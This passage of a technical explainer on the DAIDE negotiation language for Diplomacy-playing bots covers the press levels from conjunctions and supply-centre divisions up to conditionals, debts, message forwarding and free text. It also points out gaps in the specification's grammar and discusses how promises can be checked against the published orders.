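There is still a hole in this deal. It obliges both powers to give support, but it doesn't oblige either of them to attack. France could leave its army in Picardy, and the server would then mark the English support `NSO`, for "no such order". A more careful proposal includes the attacks as well:

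`PRP (AND (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((ENG FLT HEL) MTO KIE)) (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) SUP (ENG FLT HEL) MTO KIE)))`

If the powers submit all four orders, each attack succeeds with a strength of two against one, but `AND` doesn't guarantee that they will submit them.

The parts of an `AND` can have different durations. If England added `PCE (ENG FRA)` to the package, the peace would continue after the four orders had expired. *Coding Press* describes arrangements as simply the sum of their parts, which seems the natural reading.

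`ORR` is for alternatives. Suppose the two powers want Germany out of Belgium but haven't settled which of them will take it. The fleet in the North Sea and the army in Picardy can both move there, and each can support the other. England proposes that one of them help the other in:

`PRP (ORR (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL)))`

France can accept, but it can't choose between the alternatives in its reply, because a `YES` repeats the whole proposal. Under the specification, the powers should accept or reject the group and then, if necessary, use further press to decide which part will happen.

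France and England still need to agree on which unit will support the other. If the conversation ends with France's `YES`, each power might order its unit to support the other's. Neither unit would then attack, so both orders would come back marked `NSO` and the German army would stay in Belgium. Neither power would have broken the agreement, because `ORR` is inclusive and allows them to carry out more than one of the alternatives. To avoid this, France should follow its `YES` with a proposal for one of the two supports and wait for England to accept.

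When one power controls all the alternatives, the others may not need to know which it will choose. England could promise that its London fleet will either hold or go to Yorkshire:

`PRP (ORR (XDO ((ENG FLT LON) HLD)) (XDO ((ENG FLT LON) MTO YOR)))`

If France only cares about the Channel, it can accept and leave the matter there.

A level 30 message can contain one `AND` or one `ORR`, but not both, and each needs at least two parts. So the powers can't yet offer a choice between two plans for Belgium that each combine an attack and a support.

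At level 30, the grammar allows `AND` and `ORR` only immediately inside a `PRP`, a restriction that the main text doesn't mention. A strict server would therefore reject `PRP (NAR (AND …))`, the obvious way to undo a whole package. England and France can get the same result by using a separate `NAR` for each part, as in `PRP (AND (NAR …) (NAR …))`.

### Level 40: who gets what in the end

Apart from demilitarised zones, everything the two powers could say about the map up to level 30 concerned orders for the next suitable turn. An alliance against Germany raises a longer-term question, which is how to share the winnings. At level 40 England can propose a division:

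`PRP (SCD (ENG KIE HOL DEN) (FRA BEL BER))`

England is to have Kiel, Holland and Denmark, and France is to have Belgium and Berlin. Munich isn't listed, so the division doesn't affect it. A single `SCD` can give centres to several powers, so `AND` isn't necessary.

The specification calls this a long-term plan. It doesn't require anyone to take the centres this turn or in any particular order, or to help the other power take theirs. England could capture all three of its centres before France captured any without breaking the agreement. If France is worried about that, it can use `AND` to combine the division with this turn's support into Belgium.

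Programmers should follow the specification's brackets rather than those in Albert's notes. The examples in *Coding Press* put an extra pair around the whole division, as in `SCD((FRA HOL))`. The formal grammar requires `SCD (FRA HOL)`, and a server that checks syntax would reject the version with extra brackets. The grammar also allows `UNO`, the token for "unowned", in place of a power. The main text doesn't explain what agreeing on `SCD (UNO DEN)` would mean. Presumably neither power would take Denmark, but in this position it would then stay German rather than become unowned.

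The other new token, `OCC`, is about where units stand. France's share includes Berlin, which its army in Munich can attack, and a fleet in the Baltic Sea could support that attack. So France asks England to put one there:

`PRP (OCC (ENG FLT BAL))`

The fleet in the Helgoland Bight needs at least two moves to reach the Baltic, by way of Kiel or Denmark. With an `XDO`, France could only have asked for the first move. `OCC` gives the destination and leaves the route and the timing to England, which may also send a different fleet. If the type of unit doesn't matter, the token `UNT` can replace it, as in `OCC (FRA UNT BUR)` for any French unit in Burgundy.

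`SCD` could not have expressed this request, since the Baltic is not a supply centre. `SCD` and `OCC` differ even for provinces that are supply centres, because a power keeps a centre after its unit leaves, until another power captures it. `OCC` requires the unit to be there at some point, but the specification doesn't define how long it must stay. England could move a fleet into the Baltic and out again before the French army was ready, and still claim to have kept the agreement.

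A bot at level 40 might not be able to use `OCC`, because the grammar lists the token at level 40 but doesn't list the unit description that must follow it until level 50. This is surely a mistake, but a server built mechanically from the grammar would reject every `OCC` in a level 40 game.

### Level 50: choosing between plans

At level 50 the powers can put `AND` and `ORR` inside each other. England can now offer two complete plans for Belgium:

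`PRP (ORR (AND (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))) (AND (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL)) (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) SUP (ENG FLT NTH) MTO BEL))))`

In the first plan France attacks and England supports, and in the second they swap roles. The powers still have to choose a plan in a further exchange, but they can no longer satisfy the agreement by each supporting the other, because both plans require an attack. The inclusive `ORR` causes no problem here either, because a unit can carry out only one order in a turn, so nobody can follow both plans at once.

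The specification's own example of nesting doesn't follow its grammar. It offers a choice in which a French army moves from Paris to Picardy, or else that army and a German army from Munich both move to Burgundy. The second option is an arranged standoff, which keeps Burgundy empty. But the example gives the orders without `XDO`. The first one reads `((FRA AMY PAR) MTO PIC)`, whereas the grammar allows only arrangements inside an `ORR` or an `AND`, and an order becomes an arrangement only when `XDO` comes before it. The corrected message is:

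`PRP (ORR (XDO ((FRA AMY PAR) MTO PIC)) (AND (XDO ((FRA AMY PAR) MTO BUR)) (XDO ((GER AMY MUN) MTO BUR))))`

The omission of `XDO` from the level 50 example looks like a slip rather than a shorthand, since the specification's later example for level 100 includes it. SHADE-AI also includes it in the sample order proposal for its parser. If a bot copied the level 50 example, a strict server would probably return the message in a `HUH`, with `ERR` before the bracket that opens the first French unit.

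Level 50's only new token is `CHO`, short for "choose". It takes a minimum and a maximum, followed by the arrangements to choose from. In the specification's example, the choice is two centres out of three:

`CHO (2 2) (SCD (ENG NWY)) (SCD (ENG DEN)) (SCD (ENG SWE))`

England gets two of Norway, Denmark and Sweden. The minimum and maximum are the same, so it must be exactly two.

`AND` and `ORR` are special cases of `CHO`. With three parts, `AND` is equivalent to `CHO (3 3)` and `ORR` to `CHO (1 3)`. `CHO (1 1)` is the exclusive "or" that level 30 lacked. If England had used it for the two supports into Belgium, the powers would have broken the agreement by giving both.

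Back in the 1903 position, France may feel that three German centres are too many for England. It makes a counter-offer of any two:

`PRP (CHO (2 2) (SCD (ENG KIE)) (SCD (ENG HOL)) (SCD (ENG DEN)))`

This is hard to say without `CHO`. France could list the three possible pairs, each in an `AND`, and put them in an `ORR`. But because `ORR` is inclusive, England could take all three pairs, and therefore all three centres. France would have to add a `NOT` to rule that out. Longer lists soon become impractical. Choosing five things out of ten would take 252 `AND`s, one for each possible combination.

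The specification doesn't settle who chooses. England may assume it can, since the centres are for England, while France may assume it can, since it made the offer. France's proposal also leaves the third centre unassigned. After England replies `YES`, the two still need another exchange. England might propose `PRP (SCD (ENG KIE HOL) (FRA DEN))`, which would settle both questions if France accepts.

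## What do levels 60 to 130 add?

Up to level 50, most new tokens add something the powers can agree on. Level 60 adds new ways to discuss arrangements they can already express. *Coding Press* notes that players can insist on an arrangement, ask about it or state it as fact, as well as propose it. Levels above 60 add open questions, accusations, dates, conditions, debts, forwarded messages and requests for reasons.

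These tokens belong to three grammatical types: arrangements, messages (such as `PRP`) that do something with an arrangement, and replies. The types determine what can go inside what, and this becomes important at level 100.

| Level | Form | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | `INS (arrangement)` | Message | The sender insists on this. |
| 60 | `QRY (arrangement)` | Message | Is this true? |
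| 60 | `SUG (arrangement)` | Message | This would be good for all of us. |
| 60 | `THK (arrangement)` | Message | The sender thinks this is true. |
| 60 | `IDK (message)` | Reply | I don't know. |
| 70 | `WHT (unit)` | Message | What should this unit do? |
| 70 | `HOW (province)` or `HOW (power)` | Message | How should we attack this? |
| 80 | `EXP (turn) (message or reply)` | Message | You sent this, so explain your moves. |
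| 80 | `SRY (EXP …)` | Reply | I'm sorry. |
| 90 | `FOR (turn) (arrangement)` | Arrangement | The arrangement applies to this turn. |
| 100 | `IFF (condition) THN (message) ELS (message)` | Message | If, then, otherwise |
| 110 | `XOY (power) (power)` | Arrangement | The first power owes the second. |
| 110 | `YDO (power) (unit) …` | Arrangement | This power controls these units. |
| 120 | `SND (power) (power …) (message or reply)` | Arrangement | The first power sends this to the others. |
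| 120 | `FWD (power …) (power) (power)` | Arrangement | The second party forwards what it receives from the first to the third. |
| 120 | `BCC (power) (power …) (power)` | Arrangement | The first party copies what it sends to the second to the third. |
| 120 | `FRM (power) (power …) (message or reply)` | Message | The first power sent this to the others. |
| 130 | `WHY (message)` | Reply | Why? |
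| 130 | `POB (WHY …)` | Reply | The board or the earlier moves suggest it. |

### Level 60: insisting, asking and suggesting

`INS` has the same syntax and the same replies as `PRP`, but it implies that relations will get worse if the other power refuses. England might send France `INS (DMZ (FRA) (ECH))` to demand that France stay out of the English Channel, and France can still answer `REJ`.

When the sender can carry out the arrangement alone, `INS` works as an announcement. If England sends `INS (XDO ((ENG FLT LON) MTO ECH))`, France should expect the move whatever it replies. If France replies `YES`, England is committed to the move it threatened, because under the DAIDE specification a `YES` to an `INS` creates an agreement just as a `YES` to a `PRP` does.

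`QRY` asks whether an arrangement is true. If England sends Germany `QRY (PCE (GER ITA))`, it is asking whether Germany and Italy are at peace. Germany can use the ordinary replies or one of five new ones:

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `FCT (QRY (PCE (GER ITA)))` | They are at peace. |
| `FCT (NOT (QRY (PCE (GER ITA))))` | They are not at peace. |
| `THK (QRY (PCE (GER ITA)))` | Germany thinks they are. |
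| `THK (NOT (QRY (PCE (GER ITA))))` | Germany thinks they are not. |
| `IDK (QRY (PCE (GER ITA)))` | Germany doesn't know. |

A plain `YES` is also legal, but its meaning is less clear, because the specification defines it as accepting an arrangement and a question doesn't propose one. Presumably it means the same as `FCT`. It can't accidentally create a peace, since only `PRP` and `INS` lead to agreements.

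A `QRY` has to contain a complete arrangement, so players can use it only for yes-or-no questions. "Who are your allies?" has no direct translation at any formal level. When Norman described this level in 2003, his example was asking whether there is an alliance between England and France. That question doesn't quite fit the grammar, because every `ALY` must name an enemy. A player would have to ask about an alliance against Germany, `QRY (ALY (ENG FRA) VSS (GER))`, and then about each of the other possible enemies, or join all the possibilities with `ORR`.

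`SUG` is for things that would benefit the sender and every recipient but that none of them controls. In the specification's example, Italy can send `SUG (XDO ((RUS FLT SEV) MTO BLA))` to tell Austria that both would gain if Russia moved to the Black Sea. A `YES` from Austria means only that it shares the opinion. If Italy used `PRP` instead, a `YES` could count as an agreement about Russia's fleet.

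Players can also send `THK` without waiting for a question, just as they can send `FCT`. An unprompted `THK (PCE (GER ITA))` means the same as the reply `THK (QRY (PCE (GER ITA)))`. A player can use `THK` instead of `FCT` to pass on a guess without presenting it as a fact.

### Level 70: asking for ideas

Level 70 adds two open-ended questions, `WHT` and `HOW`. A power sends `WHT` to ask what a unit should do, and the purpose depends on who owns the unit. If France sends England `WHT (FRA AMY PIC)`, it wants advice about its own army. If it sends `WHT (ENG FLT NTH)`, it wants to know what England is planning. France can send `HOW (BEL)` to ask how the two powers should attack Belgium, or `HOW (GER)` to ask the same about Germany as a whole.

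England answers with an ordinary proposal or insistence, such as `PRP (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))`. This doesn't repeat the question, so France has to infer that it is the answer. It also commits England's fleet if France replies `YES`, though France may have wanted only information. A cautious bot could send its plan as a `THK` instead, but the specification doesn't list that among the answers to `WHT`.

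England can refuse to answer with `BWX`, or send `REJ (HOW (BEL))` to say that they should leave Belgium alone. The main text also lets it answer either question with `IDK` if it has no suggestion. But the formal grammar has forms of `IDK` only for several other kinds of message, not for `WHT` or `HOW`, so a bot could not send this reply on a server that followed the grammar.

### Level 80: confronting a power with its own words

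Suppose that in spring 1902 France broke its agreement with England and Germany about Burgundy by moving its army there from Marseilles. In the fall England sends France:

`EXP (SPR 1902) (YES (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR))))`

The second part is France's acceptance of the demilitarised zone. England is asking France to explain its spring moves in view of that message. An `EXP` doesn't identify the order that caused the complaint, so the French bot has to compare its orders with the message to find the conflict.

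France answers by repeating the whole accusation after one of these tokens:

| Token | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `YES` | France knows about the conflict and gives no explanation. |
| `REJ` | France didn't send that message. |
| `IDK` | There is nothing to explain, because the message and the moves don't conflict. |
| `SRY` | France is sorry. |
| `BWX` | It is none of England's business. |

`IDK` expresses ignorance in reply to a question, but in reply to an accusation it is a flat denial. Programmers need to be careful with it, because a bot that sends `IDK` when it can't work out what England is accusing it of is telling England that it did nothing wrong.

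The editors expected that a `YES` or a `BWX` would often lead to `INS (NOT (PCE (ENG FRA)))`, which ends the peace. They didn't suggest what should follow a `SRY`. The apology doesn't oblige France to leave Burgundy, so England would have to propose or insist on that separately.

### Level 90: dates, and the order of `FOR` and `NOT`

`FOR` attaches a turn, or a period with a first and last turn, to an arrangement. The date overrides whatever duration the arrangement would otherwise have. This solves several of the problems that England and France had in the 1903 position:

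- They can agree in spring on a support for the fall, with `FOR (FAL 1903) (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))`.
- They can limit a retreat agreement to this spring, with `FOR (SUM 1903) (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) RTO BUR))`, so that it doesn't come back to life years later.
- They can make a peace that expires, with `FOR ((SPR 1903) (FAL 1904)) (PCE (ENG FRA))`.
- France can say when it needs the English fleet in the Baltic, with `FOR (FAL 1903) (OCC (ENG FLT BAL))`.

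The order of `FOR` and `NOT` matters a great deal. Suppose a Turkish army holds Bulgaria. Russia can attack it from Rumania with support from a fleet in the Black Sea, but the attack will fail as long as an Austrian army in Serbia supports the Turkish one. Russia therefore asks Austria to stop, and has two ways to write the request:

`PRP (FOR ((SPR 1902) (SPR 1903)) (NOT (XDO ((AUS AMY SER) SUP (TUR AMY BUL)))))`

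`PRP (NOT (FOR ((SPR 1902) (SPR 1903)) (XDO ((AUS AMY SER) SUP (TUR AMY BUL)))))`

If `FOR` is outside, Austria promises to withhold the support in all three movement turns of the period (spring 1902, fall 1902 and spring 1903), but if `NOT` is outside, it promises only to withhold the support in at least one of them.

| When Austria supports Bulgaria | `FOR (period) (NOT (support))` | `NOT (FOR (period) (support))` |
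|---|---|---|
| Never | Kept | Kept |
| Spring 1902 only | Broken | Kept |
| Spring and fall 1902 | Broken | Kept |
| All three turns | Broken | Broken |

Austria can give or withhold the support in each of the three turns, which makes eight possible patterns. The first agreement allows one of them and the second allows seven. The second is nearly useless to Russia, because Russia can't tell from it which turn will be safe for the attack.

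It may be worth even less than that, because spring 1902 to spring 1903 also includes two retreat turns and a winter adjustment, when nobody can order a support. Under a literal reading, those turns already satisfy the second agreement, so Austria could support Bulgaria in all three movement turns. The same reading would make it impossible to keep a promise to give a support for the whole period. A sensible bot would count only the turns in which the order is valid, but the specification doesn't state this rule.

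If Turkey wanted Austria to give the support at least once, the logical form would be `NOT (FOR (period) (NOT (support)))`, a double negative, which players should avoid according to the specification. Turkey can instead write a separate `FOR` for each of the three turns and join them with `ORR`.

A `FOR` can't directly contain another `FOR`. To plan for two turns, the powers put two dated arrangements inside an `AND`. The grammar also doesn't allow a `NAR` inside a `FOR`, although the main text has no such restriction. If England and France wanted to suspend their demilitarised zone in the Channel for one turn, a strict server would reject the natural phrasing, `FOR (SPR 1903) (NAR (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH)))`, but accept `NAR (FOR (SPR 1903) (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH)))`.

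### Level 100: offers and threats with conditions

DAIDE's `IFF` means "if", spelled with an extra "F" to make three letters, and not "if and only if" as "iff" does in logic. `THN` introduces what applies if the condition is met, and the optional `ELS` introduces what applies otherwise.

The specification's example makes sense as a message from England to Russia in fall 1901. Russia, with a fleet in the Gulf of Bothnia, and Germany, with one in Denmark, can both attack Sweden. England's fleet in Norway could support either. England worries that Russia will build another fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg, next to Norway.

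| Part of the message | In English |
|---|---|
| `IFF (NOT (XDO ((RUS FLT (STP NCS)) BLD)))` | If you don't build a fleet on the north coast of St Petersburg, |
| `THN (PRP (FOR (SPR 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (RUS FLT GOB) MTO SWE))))` | I propose to support your fleet into Sweden in spring 1902. |
| `ELS (INS (FOR (SPR 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (GER FLT DEN) MTO SWE))))` | Otherwise, I will support the German fleet into Sweden. |

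The offer uses `PRP` and the threat uses `INS`. The condition begins with `NOT` because the editors recommend wording these messages so that the recipient prefers the `THN` part. The dates are necessary because without them England's support would apply to the next movement turn, fall 1901, before Russia can build anything.

`THN` and `ELS` each take a message, not an arrangement. That is a change from DAIDE's parent language. In Loeb's example of a French threat, the terms for peace and no peace come directly after `THN` and `ELS`. In DAIDE, France has to propose the one and insist on the other:

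`IFF (DMZ (ENG) (PAR BRE MAR)) THN (PRP (PCE (ENG FRA))) ELS (INS (NOT (PCE (ENG FRA))))`

France should probably also put a `FOR` in the condition. Without one, the demilitarised zone has no end date, so England could never finish keeping out of French territory, and it would be unclear when France's offer took effect.

The editors didn't discuss the consequences of their choice, so the rest of this analysis is an interpretation of the grammar. Under this interpretation, `IFF` makes the act of proposing conditional. It doesn't express a conditional promise, such as "England supports Russia if Russia builds no fleet", that the powers could accept, forbid or combine with other promises.

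Philosophers and linguists draw a similar distinction for ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) separates conditional statements from conditional commands, promises, offers and questions. The linguist Krifka, in *Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals in Commitment Spaces*, argues that conditional sentences in general are conditional speech acts, and that this accounts for the limits on embedding them in other sentences. DAIDE's conditionals have strict limits of the same kind. In these examples, `a`, `b` and `c` are any arrangements:

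| Message | Does it fit the grammar? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `PRP (IFF (a) THN (PRP (b)))` | No | `PRP` takes an arrangement, and `IFF` is a message. |
| `IFF (a) THN (YES (PRP (b)))` | No | `YES` is a reply, so a power can't accept something conditionally. |
| `IFF (a) THN (QRY (b))` | Yes | `QRY` is a message, so a power can ask a conditional question. |
| `IFF (a) THN (IFF (b) THN (PRP (c)))` | Yes | The inner `IFF` is a message too. |
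| `PRP (SND (FRA) (GER) (IFF (a) THN (PRP (b))))` | Yes, from level 120 | `SND` is an arrangement that contains a message. |

For the same reason, `IFF` can't go inside `AND`, `ORR`, `NOT` or `FOR`, so England can't offer two conditional promises that Russia must accept or reject together.

A more serious problem is that the specification doesn't make clear what a `YES` to the Sweden message would mean. Russia might think it settles the matter, so that England must give the support if there is no new fleet. England might think that its proposal is only made after the winter, once the condition has been met, and that Russia will have to accept it then. Under England's interpretation, it could wait until Russia had given up the fleet and then withdraw the offer with `CCL`. Russia also can't accept the offer while rejecting the threat, because its reply has to repeat the entire message.

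The powers can avoid this by writing the promise as an arrangement. In elementary logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B". Here A is itself negative (Russia doesn't build), so England can propose that either Russia builds the fleet or England gives the support:

`PRP (ORR (XDO ((RUS FLT (STP NCS)) BLD)) (FOR (SPR 1902) (XDO ((ENG FLT NWY) SUP (RUS FLT GOB) MTO SWE))))`

If Russia replies `YES`, Russia and England have an agreement at once. Russia is still free to build, but if it doesn't, England must give the support to keep the agreement. This version needs nothing above level 90, and powers can combine it with other arrangements. However, it sounds less like an offer, and a bot that looks for offers in `IFF` messages might not recognise it as one.

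The substitution works much less well for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a standard objection to treating "if A, then B" as "not A, or B": anyone who thinks A is unlikely must then think the conditional is likely, whatever B is. Suppose Germany asks England whether it is true that Russia either won't build the fleet or will attack Norway. If England is nearly sure that Russia won't build, the honest answer is yes, even if England thinks a new Russian fleet would be harmless. Germany would learn more by sending `IFF (build) THN (QRY (attack))`, asking England to suppose that the fleet exists and then say what it expects.

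### Level 110: debts and puppets

`XOY (ENG) (FRA)` means that England owes France. It lets a power ask for help now and offer to return the favour later, before anyone knows how. England could use it to ask France for support into Kiel:

`PRP (AND (XDO ((FRA AMY MUN) SUP (ENG FLT HEL) MTO KIE)) (XOY (ENG) (FRA)))`

The message doesn't include the size of the debt. Under the specification, the size depends on context, so England owes France "the value of the support". England may value that at one support order in return, while France may value it at a supply centre, since England gained one. There is also no token for settling a debt. If England does something for France and both think it was enough, they could agree on `NAR (XOY (ENG) (FRA))` to clear the debt. A second favour is a bigger problem, because another `XOY (ENG) (FRA)` is identical to the first and doesn't show that England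 now owes twice as much. D-Brane, a later research bot, used numbers for owed favours.

The editors also forgot to give `XOY` a duration. Arrangements last one turn unless their descriptions give a different duration, so a bot that applied this rule literally would treat its debts as expired when the turn ended.

`YDO` gives one power control over another's units. An Austria reduced to a single army, hoping to survive, might offer Italy control of it by sending `PRP (YDO (ITA) (AUS AMY TRI))`. Italy would then propose the army's orders, such as `PRP (XDO ((AUS AMY TRI) MTO BUD))`. Austria still has to submit the order itself, because the server would reject it from Italy.

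`YDO` has no stated duration either. Austria can extend the arrangement with `FOR`, but the grammar identifies a unit by its province, so once the army moves to Budapest, `(AUS AMY TRI)` no longer describes it. To be safe, the two powers then need a new agreement.

### Level 120: asking others to talk, and passing on what they said

At level 120, powers can make agreements about messages. England can ask France to propose an empty Burgundy to Germany:

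`PRP (SND (FRA) (GER) (PRP (DMZ (FRA GER) (BUR))))`

If France says `YES` to England, it has agreed to send the inner proposal. It hasn't agreed with Germany on anything yet.

`FWD` and `BCC` set up continuing surveillance of messages between powers. Under `FWD (ENG ITA) (GER) (FRA)`, Germany forwards to France everything it receives from England or Italy. Under `BCC (GER) (ENG ITA) (FRA)`, Germany sends France a copy of everything it writes to England or Italy. France needs both arrangements to see both sides of the conversation.

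The powers end either arrangement by agreeing on `NOT (FWD …)` or `NOT (BCC …)`. This use of `NOT` is an exception, because normally `NOT` promises the opposite and `NAR` cancels. If Germany and England agreed on `NOT (FWD …)`, a German bot following the specification might think it was free to forward messages when it liked, while England, reading `NOT` in the usual way, thought Germany had promised not to forward them.

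The forwarded messages themselves use `FRM`. If France passes on a German proposal, England receives:

`FRM (FRA) (ENG) (FRM (GER) (FRA) (PRP (ALY (FRA GER) VSS (ENG))))`

The server wrote the outer `FRM`, so England can be sure the message came from France. France wrote the inner one and may have made it up. The specification warns that there is "no guarantee that the forwarded message is genuine", and the language has no signature or other way to prove that it is. England can ask Germany, but Germany would have a good reason to deny a real proposal.

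Forwarding agreements can also create loops. Suppose France forwards Germany's messages to England, England forwards France's messages to Germany, and Germany forwards England's messages to France. A single German message to France could then circulate forever, gaining another `FRM` at each step. To prevent this, a bot following the specification should not forward a message to a power if the message already contains a `FRM` from the bot to that power. In this case, the message goes from Germany to France, to England, and back to Germany, which finds `FRM (GER) (FRA)` inside it and does not forward it to France.

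### Level 130: asking for reasons

With `WHY`, a power can ask for the reason behind a `THK`, `FCT`, `SUG`, `PRP` or `INS`. The answer can be another fact or opinion, a forwarded message, or anything else that adds information. DAIDE has no token for "because", so the power that asked has to assume that the next message is the reason and work out how it supports the claim.

`POB` is the only predefined reason. It means that the board position or the moves so far suggest the conclusion. A bot can't use it to point to a particular unit or move. The formal grammar allows it only in reply to a `WHY` about a `THK` or a `FCT`, so it can't explain a proposal, even one that the board might justify, such as an attack on a common enemy.

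The main text also lets a power refuse to explain with `BWX`, or deny having made the claim with `REJ`. Like other replies, these should presumably repeat the `WHY` question. But the grammar classifies `WHY` as a reply, and `BWX` and `REJ` can repeat only messages, so a strict server would reject both.

At this level, a power can also reply `IDK` to a `PRP` or an `INS` to show that it is undecided and would like something added to the deal. The sender of the original message has to guess what to add.

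### An accusation and its explanation

The Burgundy dispute shows how these levels work together. In a level 130 game, it is now fall 1902 and France has moved into the demilitarised zone.

| Step | From | To | Press | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | England | France | `EXP (SPR 1902) (YES (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR))))` | You agreed to keep out of Burgundy. Explain your spring moves. |
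| 2 | France | England | `SRY (EXP (SPR 1902) (YES (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA GER) (BUR)))))` | I'm sorry. |
| 3 | France | England | `THK (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA))` | I think Germany and Italy are allied against me. |
| 4 | England | France | `WHY (THK (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA)))` | Why do you think so? |
| 5 | France | England | `FRM (ITA) (FRA) (FRM (GER) (ITA) (PRP (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA))))` | Italy showed me this proposal from Germany. |
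| 6 | England | Germany | `QRY (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA))` | Are you and Italy allied against France? |
| 7 | Germany | England | `FCT (NOT (QRY (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA))))` | No. |
| 8 | England | Germany | `WHY (FCT (NOT (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA))))` | Why should I believe that? |
| 9 | Germany | England | `POB (WHY (FCT (NOT (ALY (GER ITA) VSS (FRA)))))` | Look at the board. |
| 10 | England | France | `INS (XDO ((FRA AMY BUR) MTO MAR))` | Take your army back to Marseilles. |

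France's evidence in step 5 is second-hand. France may have invented the message from Italy, or Italy may have invented the one from Germany to start a quarrel. Even if both messages are genuine, they show only that Germany proposed an alliance. Germany's denial in step 7 would still be true if Italy had refused.

In step 8 England drops the `QRY` from Germany's answer because the grammar allows `WHY` only with a plain `THK` or `FCT`. Germany's `POB` then ends that line of questioning, since `WHY` doesn't apply to a `POB`. Perhaps Germany means that Italian armies are next to Munich, but England can't ask which units it has in mind.

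### Level 8000: free text

At level 8000, a message or reply can be any string of ASCII characters, the basic set that covers English but not accented letters. The large gap in the numbering presumably left room for more formal levels. Since each level includes those below it, players in a level 8000 game can mix English with tokens.

The grammar treats text as a message, so text can go wherever a message can. England could send `IFF (DMZ (FRA) (ECH)) THN ('You can trust me')`. It could also use `EXP (SPR 1902) ('I will stay out of the Channel')` to formally accuse France of breaking an informal promise. But `PRP` requires an arrangement, so players can't propose a sentence of English, and replying `YES` to a sentence of English doesn't create an agreement under the specification's rules.

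A parser such as SHADE-AI's, which supports the language up to level 130, can divide a formal message into powers, units and orders. The grammar defines free text only as a sequence of characters. A bot also can't announce in advance whether it reads English, because none of the tokens allowed in a `TRY` stands for ordinary text.

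## Which DAIDE promises can be checked against the moves?

According to the DAIDE specification, some arrangements represent specific actions, but others, such as peace, represent concepts and "only have a vague definition". The specification also uses the idea of breach without defining it, so programmers have to decide for themselves what it means.

The published orders show whether a power kept a promise to give a particular order. Promises of peace or an alliance can't be checked against the moves until somebody defines those terms. The other arrangements are harder to check than a particular order but easier than peace or an alliance. The specification doesn't state a test for any of them, so the tests that follow are inferences from its wording.

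### What the record contains

The server publishes the orders, their results and the new positions after every turn, and the ownership of the supply centres after the fall. Three sets are enough to write the tests:

- O(t) is the set of orders that the server reports for turn t.
- N(t) is the set of units on the board when turn t begins.
- C(y) is the set of pairs of a power and a centre it owns once the fall of year y is over.

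The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". So `((ENG AMY BEL) HLD)` ∈ O(SPR 1902) means that the English army in Belgium held in spring 1902.

This record doesn't include press, the messages between players, so someone who saw only the moves wouldn't know which promises to test. Normally, then, only the parties to an agreement can check it. The record also contains only final orders. If England enters the promised support but changes it a minute before the deadline, France sees only the new order.

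### Promises about orders

England keeps the promise `XDO (o)` if o ∈ O(t), where t is the next turn in which that type of order is valid. The order doesn't have to succeed, so England keeps its promise even if an enemy cuts the support it ordered. England keeps the promise `NOT (XDO (o))` if o ∉ O(t).

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) apply the same test to promises in ordinary English. They trained a parser to extract the intended action from each message, and they count a commitment as broken if that action is not among the player's final orders. They warn that a broken commitment need not be a lie. Germany might honestly agree with England to move to Sweden, then move to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Germany's orders would look the same if it had never meant to go to Sweden.

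The test can also be too strict. Suppose England promises to convoy an army from Yorkshire to Norway through the North Sea, then sends it through the North Sea and the Norwegian Sea. The army's order includes its route, so the promised order is not in O(t), even though the army went to Norway as promised. A better test would probably compare only the unit and its destination.

In other cases it is too lenient. France might promise that its army in Munich will support an English fleet moving from the Helgoland Bight into Kiel. It could order that support and also send an army from the Ruhr into Kiel, supported by another in Berlin. The two attacks would have equal strength, so neither would succeed, even though France had kept its promise.

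Promises about later turns can also become impossible to keep. Suppose England promises in spring that its North Sea fleet will support France in the fall, but a German attack dislodges the fleet before then. The server rejects orders for units that aren't there, so the promised order can't appear in O(FAL 1903), and by the bare test England has broken its promise. Most people would excuse England for this, but not if it had moved the fleet away itself, and the specification doesn't cover either case.

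A demilitarised zone (`DMZ`) is mostly a list of forbidden orders. A single forbidden order in any O(t) proves a breach, even if the move bounces, because the specification forbids the order itself. The rule also covers retreats, so if a dislodged French fleet can retreat only to the English Channel, and the Channel is demilitarised, France has to disband the fleet to keep its word.

Powers that already have units in the zone must remove them, but the specification gives no deadline. If France agrees in spring to `DMZ (FRA) (BRE)` with a fleet in Brest, England might expect the fleet to leave that turn, while France might plan to move it next year. The specification also leaves open whether France has complied if it orders the fleet out and the move bounces. France would pass a test based on O(t) but fail one based on N(t).

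The wording is also unclear about support to hold. If an Italian fleet is already in the Channel and Italy is not a party to the agreement, England might support the fleet to hold there. The ban on "support to" the province could cover this order, or only supports for units moving in.

### Promises without a deadline

`OCC (ENG FLT BAL)` becomes true if an English fleet is in the Baltic Sea at the start of some later turn, and `SCD (ENG KIE)` becomes true if England owns Kiel after some later fall. The published record can show that England has carried out either plan, but no single turn can show that England has broken one, because England could still carry it out as long as the game continues.

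Computer scientists would call these liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. A demilitarised zone is mostly a safety property, which requires something never to happen. `NOT` turns one kind into the other. If France agrees to `NOT (SCD (FRA KIE))`, this naturally means that France will never own Kiel, and a single report of French ownership would prove a breach. England could therefore test this promise more easily than an agreement that Kiel is for England. The specification leaves open whether France breaches `SCD (ENG KIE)` by capturing Kiel itself, since it could still hand the centre over later.

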